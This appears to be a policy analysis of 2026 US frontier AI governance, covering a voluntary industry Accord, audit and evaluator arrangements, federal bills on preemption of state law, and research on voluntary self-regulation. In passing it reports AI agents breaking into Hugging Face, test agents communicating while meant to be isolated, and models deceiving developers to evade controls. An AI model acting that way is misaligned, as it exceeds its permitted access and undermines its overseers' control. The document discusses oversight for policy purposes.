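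The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is to write a report on AI risk in three areas, which *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The list does not name chemical weapons separately, though they could fall under the second area. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

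Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It could cover events that California's incident reports miss, such as the July break-in. Unlike California, however, the SI Force has no known way to fine a large developer for failing to report. If Michael's system became formal federal guidance and was strict enough, California could choose to accept it in place of its own reports.

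### The dates agreed on December 3

The Accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks. On December 3 Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, met representatives of the six companies, and they agreed on the dates below. The list comes from a White House statement on X, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

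| Date | What each company agreed to do | Part of the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
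| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Board committee |

These targets are voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding", and a company that misses a date faces no penalty under it. The wording for the board committee is softer than the rest because companies need only aim to hold a meeting, so a company that tried and failed to arrange one would still have met the target.

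The order of the dates is odd. Companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditors will check. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so its first meeting can hardly examine how well they have worked and will probably discuss preparations. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an assessment, and Stan points out that a company could meet every deadline without a completed one.

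The companies also have to decide what their controls should detect. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will announce a process to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and to ensure that models do not enter systems in unexpected ways. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that these "critical areas" are not yet fully defined.

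That definition is important because a company responding to the events of the summer might watch mainly for models acting on their own. It could then overlook a model that, at a user's request, gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen. The September text names biological and chemical threats, so a definition that left them out would weaken the Accord considerably.

The deadlines still improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none. By New Year's Day, outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company has published a roadmap.

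### Who controls the audit

An audit can reassure the public only if someone other than the audited company has a say in it. Financial auditing is a useful comparison because it resembles the Accord and has been through several scandals. After Enron collapsed, Congress required the audit committee of a listed company's board to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor. It also created an oversight board that writes auditing standards and inspects accounting firms. Investors can read the auditor's opinion in the company's annual report.

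Under the Accord, the companies set the standards, and CAISI has no assigned role in writing them. The six will meet to discuss best practices, but it is unclear whether the "minimum internal standards" in the December statement means one common minimum or six separate ones. If each company writes its own, the result could resemble the company safety policies of 2025, which differed widely in what they treated as dangerous.

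Each company also picks its own auditor. The Accord describes the auditor as "independent" but does not define the word, set qualifications, or limit the auditor's other business with the company. It also does not specify who pays, so the company presumably will. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to soften its findings. The Accord already has the independent board committee oversee the auditor, but it leaves open who does the hiring. One remedy would be to let the committee hire the auditor, as at listed companies.

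The committee's independence will vary by company. Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him, and it would be difficult for them to overrule him. A committee there might still be valuable, because directors who have read a written warning find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

The commitments on publication are even weaker. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any audits. The auditors report to the board committee, and the companies have agreed to announce only the roadmap, which concerns future controls. Some information may still reach the public because California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the role of outside evaluators in its report on each new frontier model.

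The Accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. An auditor can report a fault, and the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes it, but the company could keep training or selling the model in the meantime. In this respect the Accord is weaker than what some signatories had already promised. In their 2025 policies, OpenAI and Meta both described a level of danger at which they would halt development.

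State law could also give part of the Accord some legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety policy. If a company writes its Accord auditor into that policy and then dismisses the auditor without changing the policy, the state could seek up to $1 million for the violation.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Two signatories announced outside checks before the December deadlines were set, and the terms of those checks are clearer than the Accord's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR;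 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine what happens inside a model.

Anthropic's arrangement seems to allow deeper scrutiny. People with an employee's view of a company can notice problems nobody asked them to look for, such as test agents communicating when they should be isolated. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and anything outside all four scopes could go unexamined. But OpenAI has brought in more kinds of expertise, and four organizations are less likely than one to miss the same problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

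The rules on publication are similar. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. How much the public learns depends on how broadly the companies interpret words like "confidential". Hiding how often a safeguard failed would defeat the purpose of publishing, though hiding a customer's name would be harmless. Even so, both arrangements give the public more information than the Accord, which leaves audit reports with the board.

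The arrangement gives assessors less independence than bank examiners have, despite Anthropic's comparison between the two. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot send them away when it dislikes their findings. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and OpenAI's assessors depend on agreements with OpenAI. METR now works inside two competing companies, which should help it compare their safeguards but also makes the system rely heavily on one nonprofit's judgment and capacity.

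The Accord may have sped up these arrangements, but it is only partly responsible for them. In July, before the Accord existed, Anthropic's safety policy provided for outside reviews of its risk reports. The embedded evaluators could also serve as the external auditors that the two companies must hire by December 31, since the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator". The choices Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX make about whom to hire, and on what terms, will be a better test of the Accord.

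### The three federal schemes compared

By December 2026 the federal government had three voluntary schemes for frontier models, which overlap in places but examine different things. CAISI tests a model's abilities. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center* describes the review under the June order, which uses the National Security Agency's classified tests to identify models with dangerous cyber skills and gives selected defenders early access. The Accord's auditors are to check a company's controls and need not test how dangerous the model is.

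A new closed model from OpenAI could go through CAISI's tests, the June review and the Accord's audits. A Microsoft model could go through the first two, but Microsoft has not promised the Accord's audits. The June framework excludes American models with downloadable weights, and the Accord fills part of that gap. But its promise to monitor deployment means much less for these models, because a developer cannot watch what people do with a copy on their own computers.

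Oversight of biological and chemical risks depends mostly on CAISI, because the June review selects models based on their hacking ability and the Accord lets each company decide what level of ability is dangerous.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber capability decides which models qualify | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models' unintended access to systems |
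| Trigger | A developer's agreement with CAISI, which allows tests before and after release | A developer asks whether its model passes the classified threshold, then offers access up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A signatory trains or deploys a frontier model; no capability threshold |
| Outside check | Government testers at CAISI | The National Security Agency and other agencies | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses |
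| Publication | No general duty; CAISI or the company may publish findings | Secret threshold; the government has withheld the framework and participants' names | Public text and deadlines; no promise to publish audits |
| Penalty for refusing or failing | None | None | None |

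## Federal AI bills in 2026 and what they would do to state laws

Members of Congress wrote many AI bills in 2026 but passed none that regulated frontier safety. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In March the White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, but by December none of the three leading proposals would have displaced a stronger state law.

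### The White House framework of March 2026

Trump's December 2025 order had asked two advisers to recommend a federal law. The White House (2026) published the result on March 20 as a list of recommendations, leaving Congress to write the bill. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would have lost the power to do three things:

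- regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon";
- unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it;
- penalize developers when other people break the law with their models.

The first item would have overridden California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both regulate what developers do while building and testing models. States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of how their own agencies use AI. The effect on a state law written specifically for chatbots that children use is less clear. The December order had told the advisers to spare child safety laws, but the framework protects them mainly as examples of "laws of general applicability", which would not include a law specific to chatbots.

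Under the White House framework, Congress would have put very little in place of the state frontier laws. The White House opposed "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and preferred existing agencies and industry standards. It wanted new duties to protect children, such as age checks. For frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and plan for their risks, partly by consulting developers. California would have stopped receiving incident reports, and no federal agency would have received them instead. The framework resembled the failed 2025 moratorium in this respect, but it had no ten-year limit.

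### The bipartisan draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the states more in return. On June 4, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

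The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office shows how much the sponsors took from the state laws. As in California, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety policy, and frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, the same deadlines as California's.

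The proposal also went further than California in some ways. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its safety policy and whether the policy was good enough. The proposal would also establish CAISI permanently in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. State attorneys general could ask a court to make a company comply.

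In exchange, Congress would preempt for three years any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models". *US Federal*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that this could displace all three state frontier laws but would leave many others in place, such as those on companion chatbots. The third frontier law is Illinois's SB 315. In May, Ars Technica's *Trump loses more control over AI regulation as Illinois passes landmark law* (2026) reported that the state's legislature had passed the bill, which requires the largest developers to publish annual summaries of independent safety testing.

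The preemption would end after three years, while the federal duties would continue. States could then enforce their laws again unless Congress had extended the preemption. Legislators often find it easier to renew an arrangement that companies are used to than to let it lapse.

The draft's definitions could have made it stronger than SB 53 on incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require a critical safety incident to cause actual harm, whereas California usually does. This mattered a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and SB 53 turned out not to cover the incident. But the draft left out models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, which the state laws include.

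Safety advocates mostly liked the draft's duties but not its preemption of state laws. In a news report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so broad.

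Bullock's objection is strong because the draft would have blocked later state laws as well as existing ones. California could not have adopted the mandatory safety standards or emergency shutdown power that Newsom's administration later proposed. The federal duties roughly matched those the states had already enacted, so states would have lost mainly the ability to add new ones.

### Federal minimums and federal maximums

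A federal minimum, or floor, sets a standard that every company must meet and lets states demand more. A federal maximum, or ceiling, also sets a standard but forbids states from demanding more. Both can impose the same duty on companies, so the difference lies in the clause on state law.

Deadlines for reporting incidents, for example, differ. Suppose Congress had enacted the June draft's 15-day deadline, and on March 1, 2027 a large developer working in New York confirms that it lost control of a model and that people were hurt. The 24-hour rules do not apply because the danger has passed.

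If the federal deadline is a minimum, New York's 72-hour rule still applies. The developer has to report to New York by March 4 and to CAISI by March 16, and will probably send both reports at once. New York could later shorten its deadline to 48 hours. A 30-day state deadline would have no practical effect, because companies would still have to report to CAISI within 15 days.

If the federal deadline is a maximum, New York's rule no longer applies. The developer can wait until March 16, and New York cannot demand the report sooner, even if a string of accidents convinces its legislators that 15 days is too long. They would have to persuade Congress to change the deadline.

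In a state with no AI law, a federal standard protects people equally whether it is a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. A maximum hurts only people whose state requires more or would do so later, and a strict maximum could protect Americans better than a weak minimum. Companies prefer a maximum because it spares them from following different rules in different states.

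### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Within seven weeks, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier safety part of their draft into a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, dated July 23.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold the states use. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the developer's size over the previous three years:

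| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety policy, register with the government and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

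The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on SB 53 by counting development spending, because SB 53's revenue threshold can miss a company that spends billions on training before it earns much. But the bill would allow the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only to raise its thresholds, including the one for computing power. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the Under Secretary could not lower that threshold to cover them.

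The licensed verifier would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no comparable test of whether a safety policy is adequate. The bill's test would be hard to apply, because a verifier would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic, and the bill gives no method for doing so. A very useful model could also pass with a higher risk than a less useful one could.

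These verifiers would be more independent than the auditors in the September Accord. The Under Secretary would license only verifiers that showed they were independent of the AI industry, and could revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. Companies would have to publish the verifier's reports, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. In return, the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

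The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

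This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would give the government a new power and limit its use of existing ones. When Commerce used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June, the company had no such procedure available to it. Even if it had, Commerce might still have relied on export law by arguing that its concern was hostile foreign users, not an imminent catastrophe.

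The bill also had tougher incident rules than the June draft. It cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the July bill would have done to state laws

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption from all state laws aimed at AI development to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. But the summary gives no end date for the preemption, which would have lasted three years under the June draft.

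The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those three subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, takes this to mean that the federal rules would take precedence over new state laws "going forward". That reading would leave SB 53 in force. But Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which state legislatures had already passed. A company would argue that enforcing an old law imposes a new obligation each time it releases a model. States would answer that Congress could have written the clause to cancel existing laws if it had wanted to. Leaving this question to the courts would have been a serious drafting mistake, because developers would not have known which rules to follow.

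States would have lost control of the rules but kept a role in enforcing them. A state attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue a company for up to $1 million per violation per day, considerably more than SB 53 allows. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations of the verification rules, the state's case would have to wait.

### The September proposals and the blocked bill

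Legislators proposed more drastic powers after the summer's incidents. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had already introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, July 23, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

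Stan (2026) reported on September 14, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a draft by a group of Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally means a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders with different terms. They wanted the government to write binding safety standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to add their own rules. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, and the Institute for Family Studies, which is better known for its work on marriage and children. The groups acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary agreements, but wrote that these "reach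 only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. On September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord, one senator's objection reportedly stopped a bill that would have required safety reviews. This may have been the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but the main evidence is that the two senators had been asking for a vote.

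A senator may ask colleagues to pass a bill by unanimous consent, without the usual debate and recorded vote, but a single objection blocks the request. Senators often make such requests knowing they will fail, to put opponents on record. An objection therefore reveals very little about how many senators support a bill. The Senate's leaders can still schedule the bill for a normal vote, but most bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

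### The draft bill from Anthropic

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had long presented itself as a supporter of strong regulation, so the draft's weak points drew a lot of attention.

Under Anthropic's AI safety bill, outside evaluators would not need a government license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

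Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. The comparison is fair, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's bill would require the government to persuade a judge, perhaps when the model was already on sale. Without licensing for evaluators, a company could also hire one with little expertise or a financial reason to please it.

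The court requirement has some merit, since the June export controls had given Anthropic good reason to fear a politically motivated order. But a fast hearing after the order would address much of that concern without leaving a dangerous model available during the court case.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthropic did not answer the complaints about licensing and the court showing. The draft was only a company's suggestion, and no member of Congress is known to have introduced it.

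### The three proposals standing in December 2026

By early December three proposals had become the main candidates for a federal frontier safety law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version, though Trahan was still talking to him (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (news release, Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

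| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
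| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Government approval before release | Government standards that models must meet |
| Power to stop a model | The government can block a dangerous model | The government can refuse approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, with emergency powers to halt a model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

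Schiff's bill would create a licensing system under which a company could not lawfully release a model without a license. Companies can lawfully skip the June 2026 review, so Hashim and colleagues are only partly right to describe the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration was already doing. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress should require independent monitors at every AI company. He warned that Congress had already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves.

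The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest and most deeply. Government staff would test models before release and also before a company used them internally, which would cover the stage at which the summer's incidents happened. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face might have been able to recover its losses from OpenAI.

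The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, limit the resources used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The other two bills don't go that far, and these powers would probably be the hardest to get through Congress. They would also be hard to use well, because CAISI would need a reliable way to measure a model's abilities before it could limit their growth.

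All three proposals are federal minimums. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support is notable because the White House and many of her fellow Republicans in Congress had spent more than a year trying to stop states from doing so.

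SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would therefore survive any of the three bills. They might matter less under the SAFE AI Act, because a developer that had satisfied government testers would already have done much of what the states require. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so a state that wanted them would still have to write its own.

### What the November elections changed

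Democrats won back Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. The majority party chooses committee chairs and decides which bills reach the floor, the stage at which the House had let AI bills stall. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is now well placed to shape a Senate bill. In October, she set out six principles for AI legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

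The elections also make Congress much less likely to cancel SB 53 without replacing it. California and New York Democrats have little reason to let Congress override laws that their states' Democratic governors signed.

Passing a strong law is still difficult. Bills that have not passed expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, they will probably need Republican votes to reach 60. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His March framework opposed creating a new AI rulemaking body, and all three proposals would create one.

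Republicans could make their votes conditional on preemption, which they got in the June draft and the July bill. The sponsors might then have to choose between a federal maximum with strong duties and no federal law. Maloy's support suggests that some Republicans would accept a federal minimum, but one co-sponsor is weak evidence about the rest of the party.

Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Even if Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, those measures would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. Until then, the country would have to rely mostly on state laws and voluntary schemes.

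## Whether pledges and orders hold back stronger rules

Voluntary schemes give the public some protection until Congress passes a law, but they may also be one reason Congress has not passed one. Economists have studied this problem in older industries, especially chemicals, where companies promised to pollute less or operate more safely as the public lost patience with them.

### Why companies promise more than the law requires

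Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can forestall a stricter law by voluntarily improving their behavior. People who want the law have to organize, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the campaign costs. Voluntary improvements leave less for a law to improve, so at some point campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile. Economists often call this preemption, though not in the legal sense of the word.

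Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 50 and always succeed. Companies respond by promising safety measures worth 60.

| What the companies do | What a law would add | Does the public campaign? | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise nothing | 100 | Yes | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Promise 60 and deliver 60 | 40 | No | 60 |
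| Promise 60, deliver 20, and nobody notices | Apparently 40 | No | 20 |
| Promise 60, deliver 20, and people notice | 80 | Yes | 100 − 50 = 50 |

When the companies keep their promise, the public does better than it would with the law (60 against 50), because nobody had to pay for a campaign. A pledge that companies make purely to avoid regulation can therefore still be good for everyone. But a broken pledge does the most damage when outsiders cannot check it. If the pledge delivers only 20 and nobody notices, the public ends up 30 worse off than if it had campaigned for the law.

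Companies also have no reason to promise 60 when 50 is enough to prevent a campaign for a law. The size of the pledge therefore depends on what a campaign costs, which a government can change. Suppose an executive order threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of grants, raising the cost of passing a law from 50 to 70. A pledge worth 30 is now enough to prevent a campaign, and the public ends up with 30 even though the companies have kept their word. If public anger over a scandal instead cuts the cost to 30, a pledge worth 60 no longer prevents a campaign, because the law would still add 40.

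Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory with US data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the likelihood of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation increased. A credible threat of law can improve companies' behavior before any law exists.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad later built a model that unfolds over time and concluded that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay of a few years matters more for AI than for most industries because the world's best AI model can become outdated in less time than it takes to pass a bill.

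The theory assumes that people who hear about a pledge lose interest in a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less eager for strict environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. One of the researchers wrote for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves.

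These experiments are the most direct evidence that pledges can forestall laws, and the result for officials is particularly relevant. But the experiments measured what people wanted, and a legislature may pass or reject a bill for many other reasons. They also concerned the environment, where voters can more easily picture what a company has promised. If the findings carry over to AI, the Accord of September 2026 should have weakened demand for a law less than an industry-wide pact would have, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

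### What chemical companies did with their promises

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s, the public blamed the American chemical industry as a whole, a problem that would be familiar to AI companies. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's own board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had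 not done so by the time King and Lenox (2000) evaluated the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Otherwise, a plant making synthetic fibers would look worse than one bottling industrial gases even if its managers were more careful.

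The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than companies outside the program, and in some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower improvement because it lost statistical significance once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that the program may have done nothing to cause.

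A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that Responsible Care raised its members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that the program probably did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. They counted only accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in the hospital.

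That estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. In the raw data, members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12). The economists reasoned that members ran more dangerous plants and would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the program. When they matched members with similar non-members, they also found a reduction, but it was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

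The explanation for why the voluntary program affected accidents and pollution differently is the most useful part for AI. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, points out that an accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and that managers can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so companies saved money by continuing to release them. The program helped where the law and the insurance market already gave companies a reason to improve.

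In the early 2000s the association began requiring outside certification, a possible remedy for weak self-assessment. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. The study did not examine pollution, and its result does not prove that certification was useless, but it is a reason not to assume that the Accord's external auditors will make much difference by their mere presence.

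Responsible Care also affected how regulators treated its members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones, though their overall chance of an inspection did not fall. A pledge can evidently bring a company some relief from existing laws, even if the pledge has not made the company cleaner.

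### Voluntary programs with a regulator behind them

American nuclear power companies had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox discuss, concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

The institute had few members, and they competed less with one another than chemical companies did because the government regulated their business. More importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish a plant that ignored the institute's advice. The institute twice gave the commission its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down. This comparison leads King and Lenox to suggest that a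 voluntary program may need penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance.

Government agencies have also run voluntary programs. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 percent and later by 50 percent. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that regulators rewarded participants in this 33/50 program with less scrutiny, and that companies joined partly because they expected this reward.

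Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary programs reduce pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe one group of economists who think the programs are quite effective and another who argue "with equal conviction" that they are useless or make things worse. The effect is hard to measure partly because companies choose whether to join. A program can look effective because careful companies signed up, or ineffective because companies with something to hide did.

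### What is different about AI

AI has a few large developers, which helps a voluntary pledge work. Six companies signed the Accord, compared with about 160 in Responsible Care in 1996. Each of the six has its own reputation to lose, and the others would soon hear about a serious breach.

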